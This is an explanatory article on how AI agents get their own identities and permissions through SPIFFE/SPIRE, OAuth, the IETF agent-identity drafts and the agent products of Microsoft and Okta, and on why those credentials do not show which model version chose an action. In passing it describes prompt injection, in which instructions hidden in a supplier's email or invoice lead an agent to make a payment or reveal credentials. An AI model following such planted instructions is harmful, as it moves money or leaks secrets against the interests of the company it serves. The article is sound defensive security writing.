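# Identity and authorisation for AI agents, and the problem of tying an agent's credentials to a model version

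## Background: accounts, workloads, agents and models

Identity and access management is the branch of computer security that deals with who or what may use an organisation's systems. For most of its history, the users were either employees with passwords or fixed pieces of software, such as a nightly backup job. Companies are now adding AI agents to the same systems. An agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and uses tools to act on its output until a task ends. It may send email, change a database or pay a bill. Identity systems can usually establish which program is calling, who owns it and on whose behalf it acts, but usually not which model version chose the action. A model version is one fixed set of trained weights (the numbers, produced by training, that determine how the model responds), together with the settings its provider uses to serve it.

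A company might run an invoice agent, a program in its own computing cluster. The agent reads the mailbox where suppliers send their bills, works out what the company owes and files payments in a finance system. To read the bills and work out the amounts, it calls a model that another company hosts. It requests the model by an alias, a name that the provider may point to a different model version over time.

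### Accounts, keys and tokens

Authentication checks that a caller is who or what it claims to be. Authorisation determines what that caller may do. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which sets standards for online login, treats authentication as a prerequisite for authorisation. Once a service knows who is calling, it must still decide whether this agent may do this thing for this person now. The invoice agent can authenticate correctly and still have no authority to pay a bill above some limit.

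An identity provider stores an organisation's identities and issues tokens that confirm them. It lets an employee sign in once and then open several applications without entering another password. The finance system here is the relying party, the service that receives a credential and accepts or rejects it.

A service account belongs to a program rather than a person. Administrators often let several programs share one, so the logs show which account acted but not which program used it.

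An API key is a long secret string that a program sends with each request to a service. Keys are quick to set up, and many stay valid until someone cancels them.

OAuth 2.0 is the standard framework that lets a program get limited access to a service without handling anyone's password. A user or an administrator approves the access, and an authorisation server, often part of the identity provider, then issues an access token. The token is a short-lived signed statement that lets its holder use a named service within stated limits. For example, the invoice agent's token might allow it only to file payments.

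A JSON Web Token (JWT) is a common format for such statements. It contains a short block of structured text and a digital signature. The text holds claims, such as who issued the token, whom it describes, which service may accept it and when it expires. The finance system checks the signature against the identity provider's public key. A valid signature shows that the identity provider wrote the claims and that nobody has altered them since. It does not show that the claims are true, because the identity provider may have had no way to check them when it issued the token.

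### The agent loop

The ordinary software around the model is the harness. It builds prompts, calls tools and holds credentials. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the harness of Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, which runs on the user's own computer. The same loop fits the invoice agent:

1. A request arrives. Here it is a supplier's email with a bill attached.
2. The harness builds a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the request.
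3. The harness sends the prompt to the model.
4. The model returns text. This is either a final answer or a tool call, which names a tool and the inputs for it, such as "look up this supplier's bank details".
5. If the text is a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and goes back to step 3. If it is a final answer, the loop ends.

According to Bolin, one request can take hundreds of tool calls. The model only produces text, and the harness, which holds the access token, turns that text into requests to the finance system. The finance system therefore authenticates the harness rather than the model that made the decision.

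The model often runs on another company's servers. Codex sends each model call over the web to an API at an address the user can configure, so a company could point the harness at a model it runs itself. With a hosted model, the harness typically authenticates to the provider with an API key, and the provider's server proves its name with a web certificate, but neither check verifies the model's weights.

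In Bolin's description, OpenAI's server helps to write the prompt. The harness supplies the instructions and the tool list, but the server arranges them and controls the content of the system message, the highest-priority part of the prompt. Codex also resends the whole conversation with every call, so nothing in the loop requires the same model to answer each time. Bolin lists a change of model partway through a conversation among the ordinary events that force the server to redo work whose results it had stored. A single payment could therefore rest on the output of two models, and if the harness uses an alias, the company may not have made the change itself.

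### Four things that can carry an identity

"The agent's identity" can refer to several things. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes four, and argues that people who confuse them choose the wrong tool for the problem. The table below follows the paper's, with the invoice agent added.

| Level | What it covers | Typical artefact | How long it lasts | In the invoice example |
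|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Weights, architecture and training history | Model card, hash of the weights | Until retraining | Whatever the provider serves under the alias |
| Agent | A configured deployment: system prompt, persona, permitted tools | Agent card, hash of the system prompt | A session or task | The invoice instructions, plus access to the mailbox and the payment tool |
| Workload | One running process, container or service instance | A SPIFFE identity document | Short-lived | The particular container now running in the cluster |
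| Delegated | Authority that comes from a person or organisation | OAuth token, or a JWT with an "act" (actor) claim | As long as the grant | The accounts department's permission to file payments |

The artefacts differ in how much they prove. A model card is a document in which a developer describes a model's training data, intended use and test results. Otsuka and colleagues point out that it is a disclosure and gives no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model matches the description. A hash of the weights, a short fingerprint computed from the weight file, is stronger evidence because it changes if anyone alters a single bit. But computing it requires the file, which the invoice agent's owner does not have, and the hash does not cover the settings under which the provider serves the model.

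An agent can change while its model stays the same. The owner can rewrite the system prompt, add a tool or replace a credential, and an attacker can plant instructions in an incoming email that the model then follows (prompt injection). Otsuka and colleagues place most identity-related weaknesses at the agent level for this reason. An agent card, a published description of what an agent can do, does not protect against any of these.

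Workload identity is a verifiable name given to a workload based on checks of where and how it runs. SPIFFE is an open standard for such names. The evidence for this kind of identity is much better. One configured agent may run as thousands of simultaneous copies, and workload identity can distinguish them. It covers the container, but not what the container then does. Delegated authority is a different kind of thing, as Otsuka and colleagues acknowledge, because a model, an agent or a workload could each carry a grant from a person.

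The levels also vary independently. Two agents with opposite jobs can call the same model. More awkwardly, the invoice agent can keep its name, its container and its permission to pay while the model behind it changes completely. Otsuka and colleagues overlook this later in their report, where they write that an agent credential proves what model is running. A credential whose issuer had checked a hash of the weights would prove this, but a SPIFFE document or an ordinary OAuth token does not, and their own table places those two at the workload and delegated levels, not the model level.

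### Why companies want agents to have identities of their own

The simplest way to give an agent access is to lend it somebody else's. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how common this has become. People give agents their personal and work passwords. Developers run agents under their own local user accounts, which lets the agents do whatever the developers can do. This is impersonation, in which an agent acts for someone using that person's own credentials and so can't be told apart from them. The alternative is delegation, in which the agent uses a token that names both the person and the agent.

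Fisher and Galluzzo are just as critical of static API keys. A key does not prove identity, because any person or program that obtains it can use it, and keys are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs. Long-lived bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them, have the same weakness, though they can carry some limits on use. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates it.

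If the invoice agent uses an accounts clerk's login and pays a fraudulent bill, the log shows that the clerk paid it. If it shares a service account with the payroll program, the company cannot shut off one without stopping the other. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and other national agencies warn of a similar case in guidance reported by Enterprise Security Tech, a trade publication. In that case, a compromised agent with excessive permissions approves payments while its entries in the audit log look legitimate. The agencies recommend treating every agent as a distinct identity.

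It is hard to tell how many companies already do so. Three recent surveys address the question, each sponsored by a company that sells identity or security products. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, surveyed 285 IT and security professionals for Strata Identity in September and October 2025. Forty-four per cent said that they used or planned to use static API keys for agents, and 43% said the same of usernames and passwords. Only 28% could reliably trace an agent's actions to a human or system across all their environments. Aembit financed and helped to write the second survey, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), which had 228 respondents in January 2026. It found that 43% of organisations used shared service accounts for agents, 31% let agents operate under human identities and 52% used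 workload identities. The figures add up to more than 100%, so many companies evidently do several at once.

The results of a later survey look much better. Enterprise Management Associates questioned 202 IT and security leaders for Cequence Security, and SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) reports that 54.5% require unique agent identities and enforce the rule. Another 32.2% have the rule but enforce it inconsistently, and just 3% say that agents share or inherit credentials. Some of the difference between 3% and 43% probably comes from the questions. Asking about a company's policy invites a better answer than asking which accounts its agents use, and a company that enforces its rule unevenly could truthfully be counted in both figures. There is also reason to doubt the respondents' self-assessments, because 94% were confident that their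 agents had no more access than they needed, while about a third gave agents access scoped to the task. It seems safe to say that borrowed and shared credentials were common in early 2026, but any precise share would be a guess.

Vendors also cite the ratio of non-human to human identities, which counts service accounts, keys and certificates as well as agents. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Identity Security Landscape* (2026) reports 109 non-human identities per human, 79 of them AI agents. The research firm Vanson Bourne surveyed 2,930 cybersecurity decision-makers for it in March and April 2026. The 2025 edition, reported in CyberArk's *Machine Identities Outnumber Humans by More Than 80 to 1* (2025), drew on 2,600 respondents. Entro Security, which sells tools for managing these identities, scanned customers' systems instead of surveying people. It found over 27 million non-human identities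 in the first half of 2025, a ratio of 144 to 1, according to Cabra's summary in *What 27 Million NHIs Taught Us About Identity Sprawl, Secret Exposure*. Entro Security's *The NHI & Secrets Risk Report* (2025) gives 92 to 1 for a year earlier.

In all of these, software identities far outnumber people. The figure of 79 agents per employee is much harder to believe. At that rate, a firm of 1,000 people would have 79,000 agents, yet 58% of organisations in the Strata survey estimated that they had between one and 100 in total. Respondents to one survey may have counted every running copy of an agent, while those in the other counted only distinct agents. The figure of 79 also leaves only 30 other machine identities per employee, compared with more than 80 of all kinds a year earlier, which suggests that some respondents relabelled existing software as agents.

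There is less agreement on what an agent's own identity should contain. NIST's concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026) asked which metadata is essential, whether it should be fixed or last only for a task, and whether to tie the identity to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries. It drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). Otsuka and colleagues think identity infrastructure for agents needs designing from first principles, because agents lack the stable body and legal standing that human identity systems assume. By contrast, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), applies existing workload-identity and OAuth standards to agents and defines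 no new protocol. An IETF working group has since adopted the draft, whose authors include staff of AWS, OpenAI and Okta.

In the simple case, the second course looks sufficient for naming the program, its owner and its permissions, because the invoice agent is a client program like many others and existing standards already describe client programs. The model has no obvious counterpart in those standards. When the finance system accepts the invoice agent's token, what can the company conclude about the model that chose the payment?

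## How a running program obtains an identity without a stored secret

The invoice agent's container has to prove its identity before the finance system will accept a payment from the agent. Traditionally, engineers put an API key or password in the container's configuration, which somebody must deliver, protect and periodically replace. Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys for agents an antipattern, a common practice that engineers should avoid.

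Workload identity replaces the stored secret with facts that the platform already has. The cloud provider records which virtual machines it started, and the operating system can identify the process making a request. A trusted service can collect these facts and issue a credential based on them.

### How SPIRE identifies a process

SPIFFE is an open standard that defines the format of workload names and credentials. SPIRE is software that issues them. A SPIRE server signs credentials for one trust domain, usually the systems of a single organisation, and a small helper program runs on every machine. SPIRE's developers call this helper an agent, but it has no connection with AI, so "node agent" is a clearer name.

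An administrator first registers the invoice agent. According to SPIFFE's *Registering workloads*, a registration entry consists of a SPIFFE ID, one or more selectors and a parent ID. Selectors are properties that the process must have, and the parent ID shows which node agent may hand out the identity. An entry for the invoice agent might look like this:

```
SPIFFE ID:  spiffe://example.com/finance/invoice-agent
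Parent ID:  spiffe://example.com/node/cluster-a-07
Selector:   k8s:ns:finance
Selector:   k8s:sa:invoice-agent
Selector:   k8s:container-image:invoice-agent@sha256:4be1...
```

The prefix "k8s" stands for Kubernetes, the software that runs the company's containers. The process must run in the "finance" namespace (a subdivision of the cluster), under the "invoice-agent" service account, and from one exact container image (the packaged software that the container runs). The last selector identifies that image by its digest, a hash of its contents. According to Edera's *Workload identity with SPIFFE and SPIRE*, SPIRE grants the identity only if every selector matches.

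SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes what happens next, using a machine in Amazon's cloud as the example:

1. The node agent starts and sends the server proof of which machine it is on. In Amazon's cloud this is an identity document that Amazon supplies to the virtual machine.
2. The server checks the document with Amazon and may ask for further details, such as the machine's tags. It then issues a credential to the node agent itself.
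3. The node agent downloads the registration entries for its machine, obtains signed credentials for them in advance and keeps them in a cache.
4. The invoice agent's harness asks the node agent for an identity through a local socket, a channel that only programs on the same machine can use. It presents no password or key.
5. The node agent asks the operating system for the caller's process ID. It uses the ID to look up the process's other properties, including its Kubernetes namespace and service account.
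6. If those properties match the entry, the node agent hands over the credential.

The credential is either an X.509 certificate, the format websites use, or a JWT. Both expire quickly, and the software renews them automatically. Kasselman and colleagues see short lifetimes as an alternative to explicit revocation, because a stolen credential soon stops working and the company can decline to issue another.

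This method still involves some secrets. The certificate comes with a new, short-lived private key. Where no cloud platform can verify the machine, SPIFFE also lists a key in a hardware security chip, an existing server certificate and a join token as acceptable proof. A join token is a secret that the server and the node agent share in advance, and it expires as soon as the node agent uses it. The company also has to trust the cloud provider, the operating system and above all the SPIRE server, because anyone who controls the server's signing key can create any identity in the trust domain.

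### What SPIRE checks before it issues a credential

The procedure establishes a good deal about where the invoice agent runs and much less about how it will behave.

| Property | Does SPIRE check it at issuance? |
|---|---|
| Host machine | Yes, through the cloud provider's document or another proof |
| Kubernetes namespace and service account | If a selector names them |
| Container image digest | If a selector names it |
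| User ID, group ID, file path, hash of the program file | If a selector names them |
| System prompt, tool list, model alias | Only where they are inside an image whose digest a selector names |
| Model version behind the alias | No, when another company hosts the model |
| Emails and other text that enter the prompt | No |
| Person for whom the agent is working | No |

The administrator's choice of selectors determines which software can get the identity. If the entry above had only the namespace and the service account, SPIRE would give the invoice agent's name to any software deployed under that account, even a completely rewritten harness. Including the image digest prevents this, but every new release then needs a new entry, which gives busy administrators a reason to leave the digest out. A guide by the security vendor Evertrust also mentions the hash of the program file. This is a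 weaker check for a harness written in Python, because the program file is then the Python interpreter rather than the company's own code.

Even an exact digest does not cover what the harness loads after it starts. Many harnesses read their system prompt from a database and their model alias from a configuration setting, and either can change without changing the digest. If the company ran its own model and packed the weights into the image, the digest would cover them. But the invoice agent's model runs on another company's servers, which the node agent cannot inspect.

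Standards work on workload identity deliberately leaves this gap open. WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi System Environments) is the IETF working group generalising the SPIFFE approach. Its charter, published on the IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)* page, defines a workload as a running instance of software. The charter excludes work on personal identities, static software identity and provenance, deployment chains, and supply chain management. A model version is a fixed artefact, so it resembles the excluded software more than a running process.

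Despite this exclusion, the same charter calls for a token that can carry context such as platform attestation and a software bill of materials (a list of a program's components). A WIMSE token could therefore carry a statement about the model, but another group would have to define the statement and how to check it. In June 2026, the proposals for carrying attestation evidence on the IETF's list of WIMSE documents were all individual drafts that the group had not adopted.

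### Using the identity at another company

The invoice agent's SPIFFE ID belongs to the company's own trust domain, but the model provider is outside that domain and the finance system may be too. Workload identity federation lets the agent authenticate to an outside provider without the two companies exchanging a long-lived key. An administrator tells the provider once which token issuer to trust and what each workload may do. The harness then gets a signed token from its own platform and sends it to the provider. The provider checks the signature against the issuer's public key, compares the token's subject and intended recipient with the administrator's rules, and returns its own short-lived access token.

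Model providers have begun to offer this kind of federation. The minutes of a June 2026 IETF meeting, *WIMSE Interim* (2026), list federation guides from OpenAI, Anthropic and the data company Snowflake. The invoice agent could use such a service to call its model without storing an API key, but the exchange, like an API key, does not show the workload which model version answers.

The services are not interchangeable. WIMSE has not taken on federation as a work item, but its co-chair Justin Richer said at a July 2026 meeting that the three implementations differed and that the group should look into it, according to the IETF's minutes.

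### Bearer tokens and proof of possession

A SPIFFE credential in ordinary JWT format is still a bearer token, so anyone who steals it can use it until it expires. Proof of possession removes this weakness. The credential contains a public key, and the caller must prove that it holds the matching private key without sending that key.

Mutual TLS does this when the connection opens. TLS is the protocol that encrypts web traffic, and normally only the server presents a certificate. In mutual TLS the caller presents one too, and each side proves that it has the private key for its certificate. But many networks put a proxy or load balancer in front of a service. The agent's connection ends at the proxy, which opens a second one to the service, so the finance system may receive the proxy's certificate instead of the agent's.

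Each WIMSE proof token is made for a single request and can pass through a proxy. The invoice agent holds a workload identity token, which contains its name and public key. For each request, it creates a second, very short-lived JWT and signs it with its private key. This proof contains the intended recipient, an expiry time, a unique number and a hash of the identity token. A thief who finds the identity token in a log cannot make a valid proof without the private key. If the thief also captures a proof, they could replay the two together until the proof expires, so the recipient should reject any number it has seen before. WIMSE also has a method based on HTTP message signatures, in which the agent signs parts of the web request itself, including a digest of its contents. An attacker on the network then can't change the amount of a payment without invalidating the signature.

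DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), an IETF standard from 2023, gives OAuth access tokens similar protection. The authorisation server puts a fingerprint of the client's public key into the token. With every request, the client sends a signed proof that includes the request's method and address, and the recipient checks that the public key that verifies the proof matches the fingerprint.

All of these methods defend against someone who steals a token, but not against a supplier who hides instructions in an invoice. If the model follows those instructions and requests a payment, the harness will sign the request with the right key, as it would any other.

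### The IETF's framework for agents

Kasselman and colleagues assemble these parts into what they call the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). It is a conceptual model rather than a product, and it rests on the thesis that agents are workloads. At the June meeting, Pieter Kasselman argued that AI is software, so engineers are not starting from scratch and should resist the tendency to invent new "AI" protocols. The framework has several layers, each of which depends on the ones before it:

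| Layer | Purpose | Main existing standards |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Names the agent | WIMSE identifier, such as a SPIFFE ID |
| Credentials | Tie the name to a cryptographic key | X.509 certificates, workload identity tokens |
| Provisioning | Issues and renews credentials | SPIFFE |
| Authentication | Proves the identity to a tool, service or model | Mutual TLS, WIMSE proof tokens, HTTP message signatures |
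| Authorisation | Decides what the agent may do | OAuth 2.0 |
| Monitoring and remediation | Records actions and reduces access when risk rises | OpenID Shared Signals Framework |

Policy and compliance apply to every layer, and the draft leaves both to the organisation that runs the agent.

Each agent must have exactly one WIMSE identifier, which stays stable for the lifetime of the workload identity. Permissions and audit records refer to this identifier. The draft has no rule on whether a new model requires a new identifier.

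A check on the model could be part of the posture assessment that Kasselman and colleagues describe in the provisioning layer. This assessment evaluates the agent's software, configuration and surroundings before the agent receives a credential. The evidence may include measurements of the software's integrity, its supply-chain provenance or a report from secure hardware. The result can affect whether the agent gets a credential, what the credential contains and how long it lasts. But their draft doesn't require any particular method or form of evidence, so a company could follow it by refusing credentials to any agent with an unapproved model, or by checking only the service account.

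Its firmest rule about the model is that it must never have access to the agent's credentials or those for its tools, because an attacker could use prompt injection to make the model reveal them. This is good security practice, and the harness can easily follow it by keeping tokens out of the prompt. It also means that only the harness can sign requests, so these signatures cannot be evidence of which model made the decision.

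The audit requirements have a similar gap, since they do not include the model version. At a minimum, logs must record the agent's identifier, any user or system it acted for, the resource, the requested action, the decision, the time, any posture or risk assessment that influenced the decision, and any later withdrawal of access. Elsewhere in the draft, Kasselman and colleagues include language models among the things that need stable, verifiable identifiers for a complete audit trail, but they do not explain how a model would get one.

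The framework is now an official work item of the IETF's WIMSE working group, but it is not yet a standard. Charles Eckel, the area director responsible for the group, said in June that the work more or less fitted the spirit of the group's charter, although it was not clearly among the listed work items. By 9 September 2026 the group's own version, draft-ietf-wimse-aims, had replaced the individual draft that Kasselman, who co-chairs the group, wrote with colleagues. The group posted another revision on 2 November, according to the IETF's directory of drafts.

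### Platforms that host many agents

SPIRE suits a company that runs agents in its own cluster. Other companies use a hosted platform, where a team can create a new agent for every chat channel, code repository or pipeline. The person who creates the agent usually has no authority to issue credentials at the services it will use. Carleton (2026) argues in *Workload Authorization Grant* that, in practice, nobody issues credentials for individual agents, and all of a customer's agents end up sharing one.

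Paul Carleton, who works at Anthropic, proposes to reduce the administrator's work to a single initial step. The platform runs a separate token issuer for each customer. The customer's administrator adds that issuer to an allowlist on the authorisation server that protects a resource such as the finance system, and sets rules that map an agent's properties to permissions. After that, anyone allowed to create agents on the platform can do so without involving the finance system. When a new agent first needs access, the platform signs a JWT for it. The authorisation server checks the signature and returns an ordinary access token. The server must accept previously unknown agents if their issuer is on the allowlist.

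For an invoice agent on such a platform, the JWT would contain the customer's issuer, a permanent identifier for the agent, the intended authorisation server, a serial number, and the times of issue and expiry. It would also contain properties such as a display name, a namespace, groups and roles. The platform may rename the agent but may not change its identifier or reassign that identifier to another agent. In Carleton's example, the JWT is valid for five minutes.

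None of the proposed properties identifies the model, but platforms may add their own. An issuer that hosts both the agent and its model could be much better placed than SPIRE to identify the model, because it has records of which version it is serving. It could put that version in the JWT. The finance system would have to trust the issuer, because attestation of the running software is outside the draft's scope.

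The JWT is a bearer token, and Carleton lists proof of possession as an open issue. The platform retires an agent by no longer signing JWTs for it. The agent therefore keeps its access until its outstanding tokens expire, and the authorisation server is not notified of the retirement. The draft covers only agents acting on their own behalf, not for a user. Carleton describes it as exploratory, with most sections still placeholders, and states that it does not represent Anthropic's plans.

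*WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (Ni and Liu, 2026), a draft from Huawei, instead addresses who is responsible for an agent. It proposes a credential that contains the identifiers and public keys of both the agent and its owner, which may be a person, an organisation, a device or an automated policy engine. As in SPIRE, a local program passes the agent's request for a credential to a server, here with evidence from the operating system and hardware. The owner can sign the request before it leaves the agent's machine, approve it on the way to the server, or answer a separate challenge from the server. Ni and Liu warn that a compromised agent could manipulate a person into signing, and that an owner who approves requests for many machines becomes a single point of failure.

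AIMS puts the user's authority in an OAuth token, separate from the agent's own credential. The Huawei draft comes closer to tying the credential to the model than AIMS or Carleton's proposal does. Ni and Liu suggest, but do not require, formatting the evidence according to another draft, which defines claims about an agent's integrity and the provenance of its training. The February 2026 version of their own draft was due to expire on 1 September.

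### Where the comparison with workloads breaks down

The thesis that agents are workloads fits the invoice agent well. The agent runs alone in a container, so SPIRE can give it its own name.

Several people at the July meeting supported the AIMS draft, but others questioned it. One participant said it conflated definitions, and another asked whether the draft could separate "agent" from "workload". A third did not believe that all agents are workloads, and asked whether a program with only a client ID and a secret would count as one. In June, Richer had asked what it looks like "when your agent looks like a workload".

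A coding agent on a developer's laptop is hard to identify. It often runs under the developer's own user account, so some of the properties that SPIRE would inspect are the same for the agent and for everything else the developer runs. No cloud provider can vouch for the laptop either. AIMS suggested in June that the device-management software many companies install on employees' machines could supply evidence about those machines.

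SPIRE cannot distinguish between agents that run in the same process. Suppose the company adds a refunds agent and runs it inside the same program as the invoice agent, with a different prompt and different tools. SPIRE starts from the process ID, which both agents share. They also share a container, a service account and an image, so no selector can separate them, and both receive the invoice agent's credential. AIMS requires a separate identifier for each agent, which inspecting the process cannot provide. Proof of possession does not help, because both agents can use the same private key.

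The same thing happens when an agent starts sub-agents. At the July meeting, Karthik Rampalli described sub-agents that act with the credentials of the orchestrator, the agent that assigns their tasks, so all their requests to a service appear to come from the orchestrator. An attacker who takes over the orchestrator affects the whole chain.

Agents can also share an identity when they run in separate processes. Two copies of the invoice agent on one machine match the same registration entry, so the node agent gives both the same cached credential. The finance system cannot use that credential to determine which copy sent a payment. An administrator who needs to distinguish them must write narrower entries or rely on other logs.

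The simplest way to avoid agents sharing a process is to run each one in its own container, under its own service account. This uses more computing resources and is impractical for helpers that exist for only a few seconds. If agents do share a process, the program that hosts them has to tell them apart and request a separate token for each, much as Carleton's platform does. The operating system can't confirm that the host has labelled them correctly, so a fault in the host could let the refunds agent act under the invoice agent's name.

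## How enterprise identity platforms register AI agents

SPIRE can give the invoice agent's container a name, but the company also needs a record of who is responsible for the agent, what it may do in the finance system and how to shut it off. Companies keep these records in an identity provider. In spring 2026, Microsoft and Okta released products that give agents their own type of entry, separate from the types used for employees and ordinary programs.

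### Microsoft Entra Agent ID

Microsoft Entra ID is Microsoft's identity provider, and each organisation has its own directory in it, called a tenant. Entra Agent ID adds several kinds of object to the tenant, which Microsoft describes in its documentation:

| Object | Purpose | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity blueprint | A template for one kind of agent. It holds the credentials. | "Invoice agent" |
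| Blueprint principal | A record that a tenant has added the blueprint | The entry in the company's tenant |
| Agent identity | The account of one agent. It has no credentials of its own. | The invoice agent for one office |
| Agent's user account (optional) | A second account, for systems that accept only users | An account for the suppliers' mailbox, if the mail system insists on one |

In Microsoft's example, five sales teams each deploy a "Sales Assistant Agent" with its own agent identity, and all five identities come from one blueprint. An administrator can therefore revoke a permission for all of them, or disable them all, in one step. A software vendor can publish a blueprint for other companies to add to their tenants, but each agent identity belongs to a single tenant and cannot get tokens in any other.

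Owners may modify an entry. Sponsors are accountable for the agent, and the company contacts them after a security incident. Microsoft requires a sponsor when someone creates a blueprint, but its reference page defines sponsors as "users or service principals" in one place and as "users or groups" in another. The difference matters because a service principal is an account for a program, which can't be held accountable for a mistaken payment.

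Entra Agent ID was generally available by the start of May 2026, according to *Service Dependencies* (2026), a log of changes to Microsoft's documentation. Some parts, including the guided screens for creating a blueprint, were still in preview.

### How an agent identity differs from a service principal

Before Agent ID, a company would have registered the invoice agent as an ordinary application, and Entra would have created a service principal to represent it in the tenant. Agent ID keeps much of that design. In Microsoft Graph, the programming interface for managing Entra, an agent identity is a special type of service principal. Semperis, an identity-security firm, describes the blueprint as an extension of the application registration.

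The main change is that an agent identity relies entirely on its blueprint for credentials, while an ordinary service principal can have its own password or certificate. Microsoft also blocks agents from holding some high-risk Graph permissions. If a developer lists one among a blueprint's required permissions, Entra rejects the request. The other additions are mostly administrative, such as sponsors and the ability to manage all agents of one kind together.

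### Registering the invoice agent

On Entra, the company could register the invoice agent as follows:

1. An administrator creates a blueprint called "Invoice agent" and names the head of accounts payable as its sponsor.
2. The administrator gives the blueprint a credential. This can be a client secret, a certificate or key, or a federated identity credential, which lets the harness use the identity it already has from the company's cluster.
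3. Software running under the blueprint creates the agent identity through Microsoft Graph. Every blueprint has a built-in permission to do this.
4. The administrator grants the new agent identity a role in the finance system that allows it to file payments.
5. The administrator adds a conditional access policy, a rule that Entra applies when an account asks for a token. One of Microsoft's templates blocks agents that Entra rates as high-risk.

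The request in step 3 is short. Adapted from an example by Microsoft, its main fields would be:

```
{
  "displayName": "Invoice agent, accounts payable",
  "agentIdentityBlueprintId": "<ID of the blueprint>",
  "sponsors@odata.bind": ["<the sponsor's entry>"]
}
```

Entra generates a permanent identifier for the agent. The company can change the agent's display name later, so access rules should refer to the identifier.

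Microsoft recommends a separate agent identity for each agent but does not require it. The invoice agent and the refunds agent could therefore share one entry in Entra, just as they could share a SPIFFE ID.

### From the blueprint's credential to an access token

When the invoice agent needs to file a payment, its harness authenticates to Entra as the blueprint, using the blueprint's credential, and receives a signed statement confirming the agent's identity. The harness then uses that statement to request an access token for the finance system from Entra. Entra issues the token if the agent has the required permission and no conditional access policy blocks the request.

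When the agent processes the mailbox on its own, the token's subject is the agent identity. When a clerk has signed in and asked it to pay a bill, the subject is the clerk and the token names the agent identity as the actor. This second arrangement is called delegation, and the finance system can identify both parties from the token.

A blueprint can get tokens for every agent identity created from it, so anyone who steals the blueprint's credential can get them too. In Microsoft's sales example, one leaked client secret would give an attacker the access of all five teams' agents. A company can reduce this risk by using federation instead of a stored secret, and by giving agents that move money a separate blueprint.

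Disabling a blueprint is a quick way to respond to such a theft. A promotional post by Microsoft claims that it "instantly shuts down all associated agents", but the effect may be slower. Rencore's *Agent Identity*, a reference page for a governance tool that reads Entra's records, says only that disabling a single agent identity's account prevents sign-ins. Stopping new sign-ins does not stop the agent's process, and a token that Entra has already issued may work until it expires, unless the service that accepts it is notified of the change.

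Entra also has slower controls for agents that a company no longer needs. When a sponsor changes jobs or leaves, a workflow can notify the sponsor's manager and transfer the sponsorship automatically. An administrator can restore an agent identity for a limited time after it is deleted. A policy still in preview notifies owners after 60 days of inactivity, disables the identity after 90 days and deletes it after 455.

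### Agents built outside Microsoft's platforms

Agents made with Microsoft's tools, such as Copilot Studio, can get an agent identity automatically. For agents on Amazon's or Google's cloud, or on the workflow tool n8n, Microsoft documents two methods. One uses a sidecar, a small helper program that runs next to the agent and gets tokens for it, so the agent's code never handles the credentials. The other is federation with the platform where the agent runs.

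These methods give an outside agent an identity, but someone in the company must first know that the agent exists. A registry is meant to help with this by providing an inventory of agents, which can include those that don't get their tokens from Entra. Microsoft is moving its agent registry from Entra into a separate product, Agent 365, while Entra continues to provide the identities.

In its marketing, Microsoft promises "a complete view of all agents in your organization". In the same passage, it says the registry covers agents from its own platforms, agents from its partners and "any agents you register yourself". A script that an employee runs with a personal API key may fit none of these categories, so the registry is probably most complete for agents that were already easy to find.

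Microsoft also compares an agent ID to a VIN, the identification number a manufacturer stamps on a car. A car keeps its VIN when a mechanic replaces the engine, just as an agent can keep its ID when a developer replaces the model.

### A flaw in the administrator role

While Agent ID was in preview, Microsoft created the Agent ID Administrator role for people who manage agents' entries. The role was supposed to cover only objects related to agents. Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* describes how the security company's researchers used the role to take over service principals unrelated to agents.

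An attacker who controlled an account with this role could make that account the owner of an unrelated service principal, add a password or certificate to it, and then sign in as that service principal with all of its permissions. If the service principal was powerful enough, the attacker could gain control of the entire tenant.

Silverfort reported the problem on 1 March 2026, and Microsoft had fixed it in all its cloud environments by 9 April, according to *Vulnerability in Microsoft Entra Agent ID Could Lead to Privilege Escalation* (2026) by ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency response team. The role can no longer manage ownership of service principals that do not belong to agents. ThaiCERT advises companies to search their audit logs for suspicious changes of owner and for new secrets on privileged accounts, because the fix doesn't undo an earlier takeover.

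Microsoft built Entra ID's new entries for AI agents on service principals, and a role intended for administering only those entries also worked on other service principals. An attacker did not need an AI agent to exploit this, so the headline of SC Media's *Microsoft patches Entra ID bug that let AI agents escalate privileges* is misleading.

### Okta for AI Agents

Okta, whose identity provider works with many companies' software, has two overlapping products for agents. Okta for AI Agents is a paid subscription for finding, registering and controlling agents. In March, Okta (2026) said it would be released on 30 April 2026. Agent SSO, which Okta released on 24 August, comes with its standard single sign-on plans. It covers only agents that support Cross App Access, a protocol that lets the identity provider approve an agent's connection to an application so that the user doesn't face repeated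 consent screens.

To register an agent by hand, an administrator enters a name and description. If another company's platform hosts the agent, the administrator also enters the platform's name and the ID that the platform gave the agent. Okta's *Add AI agents manually* then offers several ways for the agent to authenticate:

- **Client ID only**, for programs that cannot keep a secret, such as coding agents on a laptop. A client ID is not confidential, so it is weak evidence of which program is calling.
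- **Client secret**, for agents on a server.
- **Public and private key**, for agents whose builder manages the keys.
- **SPIFFE credential**, for agents that already have a SPIFFE ID. The invoice agent could use the one it gets from SPIRE.
- **Client ID Metadata Document**, a description of the agent that its developer publishes at a web address.

An administrator can prepare several of these, but only one can be active at a time. The administrator can also link the agent to one application that controls which people may use it. The agent can then act for a person only if that person has signed in to the application.

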